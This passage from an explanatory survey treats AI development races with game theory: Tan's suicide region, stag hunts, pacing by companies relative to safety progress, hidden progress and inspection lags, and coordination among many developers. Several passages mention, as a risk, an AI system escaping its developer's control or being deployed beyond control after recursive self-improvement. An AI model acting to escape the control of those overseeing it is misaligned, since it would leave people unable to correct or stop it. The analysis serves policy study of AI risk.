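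The safer alternative is to learn before anyone deploys. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) examines when a developer should pause for safety research. In its main scenario, the developer spends its whole 12-month lead on the pause and moves computing power from ordinary research to safety, so safety knowledge grows 2.16 times as fast as usual. If safety research stays equally productive and all its results still apply to later models, the developer should pause at the start. If stronger models would make the research more productive, a later pause may be better, but the developer then faces the earlier dangers with less protection. In either case the developer uses up its lead, which it will be reluctant to do if coming second is disastrous.

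### Why investors usually wait

The most pessimistic model of when to deploy AI starts from the theory of real options, which generally favors waiting. A real option is the chance to invest later, and it is worth more when the future is more uncertain. Suppose a factory costs 100 to build and will turn out to be worth either 150 or 70, with equal probability. Building now earns 10 on average. A company that can wait until it knows the value will build only in the good case and earn 25 on average. But if another company would otherwise take the only site, waiting is worth nothing, and the first company should build now for the average gain of 10.

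Weeds (2000), in *Strategic Delay in a Real Options Model of R&D Competition*, studied two companies that can each start research towards the same patent. Only one can win it, its value fluctuates, and nobody knows how long a discovery will take. When discovery is quick, each company fears being beaten, and the first invests almost as soon as it expects to break even. Both may instead wait longer than a company with no competitor would, because each knows that if it starts, the other will soon follow and the patent race will begin. Weeds compares them to distance runners who stay in a pack until someone sprints for the finish. Both companies are more likely to wait like this when the patent's value is very uncertain and discovery is slow.

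Tan (2025), in *The Suicide Region*, finds it puzzling that the United States and China are speeding up, since real options theory recommends delay when the stakes are so uncertain. Tan's assumption that the first state to deploy AGI takes nearly everything partly explains this, because in Weeds' model an overwhelming first-mover advantage already removes the value of waiting. Tan goes further than Weeds by arguing that states will deploy even when they expect to lose by it.

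### Tan's suicide region

In Tan's model, the game ends when one of two states deploys AGI. V is the value of AGI that stays under control, and I is the cost of deploying it. The chance of keeping control is π = 1 − e^(−λτ), where τ is the time spent on safety research and λ is how fast that research succeeds. Immediate deployment would be almost certain to fail, and each further year of research helps less than the one before. A failure costs each state D. If the system stays under control, the second state receives a share k of its value (Tan writes this as S). The payoffs are:

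- Deploying first: (1 − k)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- Coming second: kπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from a catastrophe, (1 − π)D, appears in both lines. It therefore cancels out when a state compares the two, and deploying first is better than coming second whenever V is above

I/((1 − 2k)π).

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It doesn't contain D, so a worse catastrophe does nothing to raise it. A state that compared deploying with a payoff of zero would count the catastrophe in full and deploy only when V was above

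(I + (1 − π)D)/((1 − k)π).

This is the survival threshold. The "suicide region" lies between the two, where a state deploys even though it expects a negative payoff.

Suppose I is 8, π is 80%, D is 100 and the second state gets no share. The preemption threshold is then 10 and the survival threshold is 35. If V is 20, the first state to deploy can expect −12 and the second −20, so each would rather be first. If D doubles to 200, the preemption threshold is still 10, but the survival threshold rises to 60, so the region between the thresholds doubles in width. With D at 100, someone deciding for both states would count D twice and wait until V reached 60. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* also finds that developers race towards AGI at an expected loss, but only when the number of companies passes a critical level.

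V moves up and down at random in the model, but its path doesn't affect either threshold. The model shows when a state would rather be first than second, but not how long it should wait, because Tan leaves the timing of deployment and the value of waiting to future research.

### What if the rival would also wait?

Tan contrasts AGI with nuclear weapons. A state considering a nuclear first strike compares it with peace, because the threat of retaliation also deters its rival. The danger of a failed strike therefore counts entirely against striking, and a larger D makes a strike less attractive. With AGI, Tan compares deploying first with being second. The two cases therefore differ in the rival's expected behavior as well as in the technology. If a state thought its nuclear rival was about to strike anyway, holding back would not bring peace either.

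Tan acknowledges that the model starts with a race already under way and takes the rival's acceleration as given, whereas Abraham and colleagues let both states choose. The assumption matters a great deal. Suppose each state instead chooses once whether to deploy, both get 0 if neither does, and each is equally likely to be first if both do. With D at 100, Tan's own payoffs then produce four different games:

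| Value of AGI (V) | Deploying alone (T) | Both hold back (R) | Both deploy (P) | Holding back alone (S) | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −24 | 0 | −22 | −20 | Harmony |
| 20 | −12 | 0 | −16 | −20 | Stag hunt |
| 40 | 4 | 0 | −8 | −20 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 70 | 28 | 0 | 4 | −20 | Deadlock |

The changes come at 10, 35 and 60. The suicide region is exactly the range in which the game is a stag hunt, so neither state would want to deploy if it trusted the other to hold back. When V is 20, the critical trust is 25%, and doubling D lowers it to 11%. A worse catastrophe encourages restraint here because it makes deploying worse compared with neither state deploying.

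This result is more hopeful, but it depends on joint restraint lasting. If AGI keeps becoming safer and more valuable, V will eventually pass the survival threshold, and each state will then want to deploy even if the other would not. Each therefore has reason to deploy slightly before that date, then slightly before the other's earlier date, and so on, possibly back to the preemption threshold. So a pause that ends when AGI becomes worth the risk gives both states a reason to deploy before it ends. The agreement would also have to settle who deploys afterwards and on what terms.

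In Weeds' model, companies can hold back together partly because if one starts, its rival can still respond. In Tan's, the game ends as soon as one state deploys. States would have less reason to deploy first if a rival could still catch up or retaliate afterwards.

### Four ways out

Tan thinks voluntary pauses are unlikely to work because they leave the payoffs unchanged, and proposes changing the payoffs, for example by charging whoever deploys an unsafe system. Because only the state that deploys first would pay, the liability would not cancel out. In the example, a liability of 100 raises the preemption threshold to 35, and a liability of 200, or 2D, raises it to the jointly best level of 60. The first draft gave a formula implying that no liability was needed when the winner takes everything, but Tan later replaced it with 2D.

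A fine would be useless after extinction, so Tan proposes that developers put up the money before deployment, either with an independent custodian or through a catastrophe bond. They would forfeit it if they deployed without independent safety certification, whether or not anything went wrong. Tan admits that no state could put up twice the cost of global ruin, but a smaller deposit would still discourage some deployments. The larger problem is that a government can impose this rule on its own companies, but no regulator can impose it on the United States or China. A state that expected to dominate the world might also gladly give up its deposit.

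Sharing the prize would also help. The preemption and survival thresholds meet when the second state's share is

(1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D),

which is about 42% in the example. If D were 1,000, the share would have to be 49%. Tan cites proposals for a windfall clause, an agreement to distribute the profits from AGI widely. As with the prize-sharing in Roussel and colleagues' model, the winner would have to keep its promise after the loser had lost the power to enforce it.

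Inspections could make the states more patient early in the race. A leader that can see its rival is years from AGI can wait until deployment is worthwhile in itself. Late in the race, inspections might instead make them hurry, because a state that learned its rival was about to deploy could release an unfinished system first. Tan therefore recommends combining inspections with prize-sharing.

Tan is sceptical of the common hope that a serious but survivable AI accident would make governments more cautious. If the accident only makes them think a catastrophe would be worse, D rises but the preemption threshold stays the same. The threshold may even fall if each state believes that its own system is safer than its rival's. If a state thinks it has an 80% chance of keeping control and its rival has a 75% chance, the threshold is 3.75. If D then doubles to 200, the state would deploy first even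 if AGI had no value, to prevent its rival from doing so.

But an accident would probably change governments' estimates of π, which does affect the preemption threshold. If both states lowered their estimated chance of keeping control from 80% to 40%, the threshold would double to 20, and a state with V at 15 would rather come second than deploy. The survival threshold would rise much more, from 35 to 170. An accident could therefore stop some deployments but also greatly widen the range of V in which states deploy at an expected loss.

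### Is the first mover's advantage decisive?

All this assumes that the second state gets little or nothing. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy*, a plain-language version of the argument, says that nobody would normally build a product with a 50% chance of exploding, but that a prize as large as the world changes the calculation. If second place were worth more, the preemption threshold would be higher:

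| Second state's share of the value | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 35 |
| 20% | 17 | 44 |
| 30% | 25 | 50 |
| 40% | 50 | 58 |

A share of 20% moves the suicide region but does not shrink it. The region disappears only if the first mover's advantage is far from decisive.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give several reasons to doubt that arriving first would be decisive. Progress may be more continuous than people who favour racing seem to imagine, with no level of AI that lets its owner dominate a rival just one level behind. Domination might require a system at level 30 when the rival is at level 15, in which case a slight lead would not be enough. Military strength may also depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, and even a very capable AI system might take a long time to produce them because robotics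 is advancing slowly. Rendall and colleagues also allow that superintelligence might develop slowly enough for states to adapt.

A large lead may also be hard to build. If more computing power and data bring diminishing returns, pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up with it, and theft or sabotage could shrink the lead further. However, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* finds that a longer delay between a company's internal progress and its public deployment lets it get further ahead before rivals can respond. A state that kept its best systems secret could deploy them with a larger lead than its rival expected.

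The main counterargument is that an intelligence explosion, driven by recursive self-improvement, could quickly turn a short lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this might happen if better algorithms keep making further improvements easy. They reply that such a rapid process would also make loss of control more likely, and that a state cannot dominate anyone with a system it does not control. The reply is sound, but it only concerns π, and a state that stays behind also suffers from the loss of control. A higher risk therefore makes winning less valuable but does not improve the position of the state that comes second. Their points about theft and catching up are stronger objections to deploying first, because both would raise the second state's share.

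Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate their case with a series of payoff tables in which the order of the numbers matters, not their exact size. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4 (T), joint restraint 3 (R), a race between both states 2 (P) and restraint alone 0 (S). The dangers of a race then lower P to 1, and doubts about a decisive advantage lower T to 3. Racing is now no better than restraint if the rival holds back, but it is still better if the rival races. A state would therefore have to be certain that its rival would hold back before restraint was as good as racing. This puts the game exactly on the border between a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. They also expect cooperation to bring benefits of its own, and even a small one would make the game a stag hunt.

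They leave S at 0 while lowering P and T, which seems too pessimistic given their own argument. If a lead is seldom decisive, a state that holds back while its rival races should also lose less. If S rose above 1, restraint would be at least as good as racing whatever the rival did. S could rise that high only if a lone racer gained little power over its rival and caused less danger than two racers. Theft or a nuclear deterrent might protect a state from its rival, but not from a system that had escaped the rival's control.

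## Setting the pace over time when each side watches the other

A state cannot undo a deployment, but during development it can change its pace from month to month, and its rival can respond. Each side can therefore threaten to race permanently if the other abandons restraint, which would be impossible if both chose only once, at the same time. Whether the threat works depends on how soon the race could end and how quickly each side can see what the other is doing.

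### When AGI could arrive in any round

Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated choices. In each round, each country chooses the baseline or the accelerated pace, and there is a fixed probability that AGI then arrives. If AGI arrives, the game ends and the countries receive the payoffs from the one-shot version. If it does not, each country collects an interim return, such as profits from better AI products, and they choose again.

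Repeating a prisoner's dilemma does not help the countries cooperate if they know which round will be the last. Both will race in the last round whatever happened before, so neither can deter racing in the second-to-last round by threatening to race in the last. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so both race from the start. If nobody knows when the game will end, the countries can use a strategy called a grim trigger, in which each holds back until either one races, and then races in every round after that.

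Leave interim returns aside for now, and let z be the chance that AGI arrives in a given round. A country that breaks ranks gets T if AGI arrives before its rival can react. Otherwise both race from then on, and it gets P. The grim trigger therefore sustains restraint if

R > zT + (1 − z)P.

In the earlier example with c at 10, T was 70, R was 60 and P was 50, so a country that chose only once would race. If z is 10%, a country that starts racing while the other holds back gets 0.1 × 70 + 0.9 × 50 = 52. That is less than the 60 it gets from mutual restraint, so both countries do better to hold back. Restraint fails once z passes 50%.

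Abraham and colleagues stress that restraint is easier if holding back together earns good interim returns. The example shows that restraint can be worthwhile without such returns, but they can be decisive. With z at 60%, restraint becomes worthwhile again if joint restraint earns each country more than 3 in every round without AGI and racing earns nothing. Interim returns can also favor racing. If racing earns 1 more per round than restraint, perhaps because faster development brings better products, then with z at 10% breaking ranks is worth 61, and the agreement fails. A long wait for AGI gives the threat time to work, but it also lets the extra returns from racing accumulate.

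The model gives z the same constant value at both speeds, though Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that it could rise as knowledge accumulates. If both countries can foresee that z will pass 50% in a certain year and stay there, they will race from that year on. The threat of future racing then can't deter either country the year before, so both will race that year too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier year back to the present. Uncertainty about the date might prevent this, but threats will still be weakest when AGI is close. A stag hunt doesn't have this problem, because neither country wants to race while the other holds back, even in the last round.

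A country can respond only to violations it sees. A violator gets T if AGI arrives before its rival discovers the violation. When z is 10%, the chance of this is 47% if the violation stays hidden for six rounds and 52% if it stays hidden for seven, so the countries must be able to discover violations within six rounds. When z is 20%, they must be able to do so within three.

### Keeping pace with safety

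In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh take up Amodei's call for pacing and ask when two AI companies would slow down voluntarily. Each company can change its speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety, which stands for alignment research and institutional preparedness, advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the companies do.

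The companies face no danger while the more advanced one stays at or below the safety threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both companies' profits. The hazard, meaning the chance of disaster per unit of time, stays the same or rises as that company moves further above the threshold. Until a disaster happens, each unit of a company's own capability raises its profits at a rate α, and each unit of its rival's lowers them at a smaller rate β. If both companies race, they move further and further above the threshold, while pacing, which means advancing along the threshold at speed g, keeps them out of danger.

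The equilibria depend on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make a joint race worth as much as the actual, changing one:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and racing in all circumstances is not.

A company that races instead of pacing goes faster by 1 − g. If both race, each company's profits grow faster by (1 − g)(α − β), because its rival's progress cancels part of the gain from its own. Both will accept a hazard smaller than that. If a company slows down while its rival races, it gives up growth of (1 − g)α, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard it avoids is larger than that.

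With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. If one unit of time is ten years, they correspond to hazards of about 5% and 10% a year.

To see what watching each other adds, suppose instead that the companies had to choose once between racing forever and pacing forever, and could never react. Suppose also that the hazard is the same at every distance above safety, and that the companies discount future profits at a rate of 3, or about 30% a year. The paper's profit function then gives these payoffs, as multiples of initial profit:

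| Hazard | Racing alone (T) | Both pace (R) | Both race (P) | Pacing alone (S) | Game if they choose once | Equilibria if they can react |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.30 | Deadlock | Racing |
| 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.27 | Prisoner's dilemma | Racing or pacing |
| 1.2 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | Pacing |

The middle row changes most. When neither company can see the other's speed, each is tempted to race past a rival that is pacing. When each sees the other's speed instantly, a company that accelerates starts a joint race instead of gaining a lead, and at this hazard a joint race is worth less than pacing. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* proves more generally that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, a grim trigger can sustain pacing if and only if both companies prefer pacing to a joint race. Instant observation therefore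 turns this prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt, but it doesn't help in a deadlock, where a joint race is no punishment.

### Why a leader does not slow down alone

Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, just under the upper cutoff. The leader is exactly at the safety threshold with a capability of 0.2, and the follower is at 0.1. If the leader slows to the pace of safety, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. If the follower then keeps racing, the leader resumes racing too, and it has traded its lead for a short safe interval. In the paper's example, this slowdown is worth 0.3396 to the leader, compared with 0.3448 for racing from the start. But if the follower also slows to that pace after catching up, the leader's slowdown is worth about 0.370. The leader gives up the same lead in both cases, so its decision depends only on what it expects the follower to do after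 catching up.

Above the upper cutoff, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium because the leader gains by slowing down for a while, even if the follower never stops racing. Only a company with a lead can gain this way. The danger in this model depends only on the more advanced company, so a company that is level with a racing rival makes nobody safer by dropping back. When companies see each other's progress only after a delay, it remains an equilibrium for level companies to both race, however high the hazard is.

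Pacing also becomes harder to reach once the companies are well past the safety threshold. Their existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, and the companies lose growth while they wait for safety to catch up. At a constant hazard of 0.7, two evenly matched companies would prefer waiting to racing only if the wait were shorter than about 0.07 units of time, or eight months if a unit is ten years. Halving the discount rate raises the limit to about 20 months, so a patient government might pause when a less patient company would keep racing.

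Faster safety progress gives the companies more reason to pace. It makes a race less dangerous, because they get ahead of safety more slowly, but they also give up less speed by pacing, and this second effect is stronger. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs from 0.5 and 1 to 0.1 and 0.2.

Even very fast safety progress may not rule out a race. Suppose the hazard starts at zero and rises in proportion to the distance above safety. With the same α, β and discount rate, and g at 0.5, constant racing is an equilibrium if each unit of distance adds less than about 7.5 to the hazard. That limit is about 4.8 when g is 0.9. It falls only to 4 as g approaches 1, because companies that move only slightly faster than safety take a long time to get into serious danger. More safety research therefore makes restraint possible in more cases, but two companies that expect each other to race may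 still do so.

### Hidden progress

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* also includes a version with a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. Rivals see the capability only when it is deployed, which is also when it starts to bring profits and danger. A company that secretly races for the length of the lag builds a lead of 1 − g times the lag. Its rival then starts racing too but cannot close the gap.

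Below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible with any lag. If the effective hazard is above the lower cutoff and the hazard itself always stays below the upper one, pacing survives only up to a maximum lag. Once the effective hazard reaches the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, because the danger is enough to deter a company even if its rival never responds. With a constant hazard and the same numbers as before, the limits are:

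| Hazard | Longest lag at which pacing survives | If a unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | None | None |
| 0.55 | 0.04 | 5 months |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 2 years |
| 0.9 | 0.61 | 6 years |
| 1 or more | Any | Any |

The lengths in years depend on the assumed unit of time. If profits, safety and danger all changed ten times as fast, the two-year limit would be about ten weeks. But the result still shows inspectors that they need to be quickest when the danger is moderate. If governments think the danger is only just large enough to justify an agreement, a few months of hidden progress can undo the agreement.

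A company can therefore gain by giving up some secrecy, since a rival that can see its internal progress has less reason to race. The paper suggests that embedded evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, follow a company's internal research before anything is released. The limits in the table may be too generous, because in the model a secret system has no value before deployment. A developer that used one to speed up its research would benefit long before its rival could respond.

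### When news of a stop travels slowly

A delay in seeing what a rival does can also hide its good behaviour. *Racing to Ruin*, an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), studies companies that race until they stop for good. In its model, only pushing the frontier forward is dangerous, so the danger ends once both companies have stopped. If each company can see immediately when the other stops, neither goes beyond the point where further progress would be too dangerous even for a company whose rival stood still. Either company can stop at that point, knowing that the other will see it and stop too.

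If news of a stop takes time to reach the rival, the first company to stop loses ground and remains in danger until the news arrives. In the paper's numerical example, racing forever is worth about 1.2 to each company, and a joint stop is worth 10. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the news takes more than 15 units of time to arrive on average, which is 15 times as long as the average race would last before disaster. A joint stop is worth so much more than a race that even a small chance of the news arriving in time justifies stopping first.

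Faster news can still make things worse when trust is low. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each company might be facing a rival that will never stop, whatever it sees. Suppose a company thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, two rational companies can still agree to stop immediately, because waiting for proof would be too dangerous. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 units, each prefers to keep racing until it has confirmation that the other has stopped, so neither stops and both race until disaster. If it takes less than about 0.6 units, news arrives soon enough for a company to stop first and expect a rational rival to follow.

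A modest improvement in inspections could therefore destroy an agreement to stop on a set date, because each side would have a reason to wait and check. The range of inspection quality in which this happens depends on the payoffs, and in the example it disappears if trust is high enough. Governments that distrust each other could try to avoid the problem by having inspectors in place before the date, so that neither has to choose between stopping without proof and waiting for it.

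### From companies to states

Both papers model companies that maximise profits and suggest only in passing that the results might apply to the United States and China. The modelled companies lose only their future profits in a disaster, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* notes that pacing would be easier to sustain if they also counted the harm to society. A government has more reason than a company to count that harm, and this difference makes restraint easier for states.

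Pacing would also be harder for states. In the equilibrium where both companies end up pacing, the leader waits while the follower races to catch up. An American government would have to wait for China to catch up, then trust it to slow down. A company that waited would lose some profit, but a government might think it was risking the country's independence.

Raising β, the harm from a rival's progress, doesn't capture this fear. With the hazard at 0.7, raising β from 1 to 1.9 increases the longest tolerable lag from 0.20 to 0.36. Pacing becomes easier to sustain because retaliation hurts more. But the companies in this model can always retaliate, however far behind they are. A state that secretly gained a decisive military lead could prevent its rival from responding, so the threat of future racing would not deter it.

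Gan builds this possibility into a model of two states that agree to pause. In Gan's illustrative payoffs, which form a prisoner's dilemma, each state gets 2.5 (R) if both keep to the pause and 1 (P) if both resume development. A state that secretly resumes and overtakes its rival's frozen programme unnoticed gets 3.2 (T), and the rival gets 0.6 (S). If inspectors catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both get 1. A state therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%.

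The difficulty is that the time available shrinks. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster, even though the visible gap hasn't changed. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Inspectors must find violations faster and faster to keep the chance of catching them at 32%, and eventually this costs more than the agreement is worth. In the example, that happens after 18.9 months:

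| Change to the example | Agreement lasts until month |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months instead of 6 | 10.9 |
| Both states do the same amount of safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |

These dates depend on invented payoffs and costs, but the mechanism is plausible. The AI Futures Project has proposed a pause of five years, far longer than any in the table. Limiting the supply of new chips as well as their use would make a pause last longer. So would safety research, which the companies in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cannot influence. In Gan's model, matched research programmes make the pause safer and therefore more valuable to keep. But Gan counts only the financial cost of monitoring, not the secrets it exposes, which Coe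 and Vaynman consider the main obstacle to arms control.

Evenly matched states have less time. If they pause at the same level, a secret advance puts the cheater ahead immediately, so an agreement can last only if a small lead isn't decisive. In the example, the agreement lasts 12.4 months if a state needs a 12-month lead to dominate, but never starts if six months is enough. Gan also treats overtaking the paused leader as a victory in itself. In the simulation, a leader that stayed paused for the full 36 months would be overtaken but would still reach the final level of capability first, so a government that cared only about who finished first would have less to fear from cheating.

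All of these agreements rest on a threat to race, but a state that wants an agreement because it fears a race may be too frightened to carry out the threat. Gan's payoffs assume that it would, although in the simulation behind them, a race from the start of the pause carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. If the states believed that figure, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to stay paused, as in the game of chicken, and the rival would know it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race more survivable, so the threat becomes credible after about six months. By then computing power has grown, and the agreement holds only until month 10.4. In a milder version, where a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth less and the states would stop paying for inspections within days.

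## More than two developers

Gan's pause has two parties, as do most models of the race between the United States and China. Roussel and colleagues justify assuming two players by pointing to how extremely concentrated computing power and talent are, while Tan concedes that private companies and smaller states may be players too. In late 2026, several American companies were competing at the frontier, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the frontier. Each additional developer is another party the others have to trust, and its system might also escape.

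### Trust when everyone must hold back

In the RAND example with c at 30, the critical trust was two thirds. Suppose now that there are several developers and that a single racer spoils restraint for everyone. A developer that holds back gets R only if all the others do too, and S otherwise. One that races gets T if all the others hold back, and P otherwise. The critical trust is still two thirds, but it now applies to the chance that every other developer holds back. If each of them does so with a probability of 90%, independently of the rest, that chance falls quickly:

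| Developers | Chance that all the others hold back | Reliability each would need |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 67% |
| 3 | 81% | 82% |
| 4 | 73% | 87% |
| 5 | 66% | 90.4% |
| 10 | 39% | 96% |

Cooperation is possible among four developers but not among five. Once five developers have each worked this out, they also have reason to think that the 90% estimate was too high, because the others have made the same calculation.

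The limit depends heavily on the payoffs. With Katzke and Futerman's critical trust of 11%, up to 21 developers could cooperate at the same reliability. The limit also depends on why the developers doubt one another. If all of them would race for the same reason, such as a test that seemed to show the systems were safe, they would tend to make the same choice, and the chance that all hold back could stay near 90% even in a large group.

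An agreement that can survive one defector needs much less trust. With ten developers, the chance that none of the other nine races is 39%, while the chance that at most one does is 77%. An agreement could survive a defector that was too far behind to matter or that the others could stop.

### Pairs and crowds in the laboratory

The best-known experiments on group size are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's (1990) *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. Their main game was a stag hunt with seven levels of effort instead of two. Crawford (1991) sets out the payoffs in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*. Each student chose a number from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest number chosen in the group, minus 10 cents times their own number. If everyone chose 7, each earned $1.30,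 and if everyone chose 1, each earned 70 cents. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents. The students could not talk to one another, but they learned the lowest number after every round.

In this game, the critical trust for choosing 7 over 1 is 50%. In a pair, a student therefore needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to choose 7. In a group of 15, the student would need to think each of the other 14 is about 95% likely to do so.

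Of the 14 pairs that stayed together, 12 reached the best outcome, in which both students chose 7. But in all seven groups of 14 to 16 students, at least one student chose 1 in every round after the third, and by the tenth round 72% of the students were choosing 1. The students understood the game, because when van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of choosing a high number, 96% were choosing 7 by the fifth round. When the cost returned, 84% were choosing 1 within five rounds.

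Weber, in *Managing Growth to Achieve Efficient Coordination in Large Groups*, combined these results with those of similar experiments. The table shows the lowest choice in each group's fifth round:

| Group size | Groups | Lowest choice was 7 | Lowest choice was 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37 | 86% | 5% |
| 3 | 27 | 18% | 37% |
| 6 | 10 | 0% | 80% |
| 8 or 9 | 7 | 0% | 100% |
| 14–16 | 7 | 0% | 100% |

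The fall from 86% to 18% matters most for AI because one extra player is enough to cause it. But governments can talk and inspect, which these students could not. Weber notes that talking helps small groups, though large groups still struggle to coordinate. The pairs also did well partly because they stayed together. When students changed partners every round, their choices varied with no clear trend. The United States and China will keep facing each other, which is an advantage in this respect.

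Weber also found a way to build large groups that cooperate. In nine sessions, two students played first, and others who had seen the results of every earlier round joined a few at a time. Three of these groups were still choosing 7 when they reached 12 members, and two others kept their lowest number at 3 or more for at least two rounds. Five groups that started with 12 members all fell to 1, as did three groups whose newcomers had not seen the earlier rounds.

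This suggests starting with an agreement between two states and admitting others once it has a track record. However, students waiting to join could not affect the game, whereas a country waiting to join an AI agreement could still be racing.

### More danger, less reason for caution

Extra developers also affect a state that is deciding whether to join a race already under way. If any system can ruin everyone, a new racer adds danger only in the cases where all the existing systems stay under control. With p at 10% and D at 100:

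| Developers already racing | Chance of ruin | Expected loss that one more adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9.0 |
| 5 | 41% | 5.9 |
| 10 | 65% | 3.5 |

As the danger rises, a developer's own contribution to it becomes a weaker reason to stay out of the race. If falling behind lowers a developer's payoff by 5, it stays out when six others are racing but joins when seven are.

If falling behind matters only in a world that survives, however, extra racers reduce the loss that joining adds and the loss it avoids by the same proportion. Against ten racers, joining adds an expected loss of 3.5 and avoids one of only 1.7, so the state still stays out. The dilution is therefore most serious for governments that expect a rival to dominate them for years before any disaster. The calculation also leaves out the lower chance of winning a crowded race, which is another reason to stay out.

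Gan finds a different reason for companies to become less careful as their number grows. Each of N companies takes into account only one Nth of the danger its speed creates, and each extra rival gives it more customers to win by being early. In Gan's illustrative model, the number of companies doesn't change the total danger if they all move at a given pace, so any increase comes from their behaviour. With two companies, each puts 11% of its computing power into making models more capable, and the chance of catastrophe is 53%. With three, each puts in 50% and the chance is 75%. With four, each puts in 95%, the most the model allows, and the chance is 81%. Gan chose the model's settings to produce the figures for three companies, so only the comparison is informative. If each extra company instead adds a fixed danger of its own, companies may slow down as their number grows, but the total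 danger still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

With more than two companies, one company's restraint is also less reliable at slowing its rivals. When there are two, a small slowdown by one always leads the other to slow down a little. When there are three, the rivals slow down only if the prize for winning is worth more than three times what a surviving company keeps without winning. With four companies, the prize must be worth more than eight times that amount. Otherwise, the rivals speed up.

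A new developer's effect on risk depends on its goals as well as on how many other developers there are. In the model from *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, more companies make the race riskier, but UChicago Harris (2026) reports that a government-backed project that put safety before speed could make the private companies more cautious.

### The oldest formal model

Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) with the first formal version of the idea that competitors might neglect safety to win an AI race. The paper began as a technical report and appeared in a journal in 2016. Its model allows any number of teams, n. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works as intended with probability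 s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the enmity between teams.

A team that abandons safety completely can make up for the largest possible gap in capability when μ is 1, but only a quarter of that gap when μ is 4.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. The cut also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway. With n identical teams, that is one case in n, so the expected cost is ε/n. The gain and the cost are equal when

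s = μ/(en),

or s is 1 if the formula gives more than 1. An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win and so less concerned about the quality of its own system. All of them choose less safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that know everyone's. With enmity at 0.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 4, two teams | μ = 4, five teams |
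|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Extra teams lower the danger only if each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. At this level of enmity, five teams become safer than two when μ passes about 3.8, but the danger is already low by then, so there is little to gain. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help, and that splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

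AI companies know a lot about one another from their released models, so the row in which teams know everyone's capability is probably closer to reality than the exception is. In that row, the winner's safety is again its lead divided by enmity. With more teams, the runner-up is likely to be closer to the winner, which lowers the winner's safety.

Two assumptions limit how well the model applies to rival states. The first is that only the winner's system can cause a disaster, so the model leaves out the danger that each extra system adds. The second is that e is never more than 1, so a disaster is never worse than defeat. The stag hunts in earlier sections depended on disaster being worse than defeat.

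### A pact between the two leaders

Even if the United States and China trusted each other completely, they would have to consider a third developer. Suppose that a third developer could harm them as much by racing as they could harm each other. In the RAND example, they should hold back together only if they think the chance that it races is below one third. A weaker third developer would do less harm, so the two countries could tolerate a higher chance that it races.

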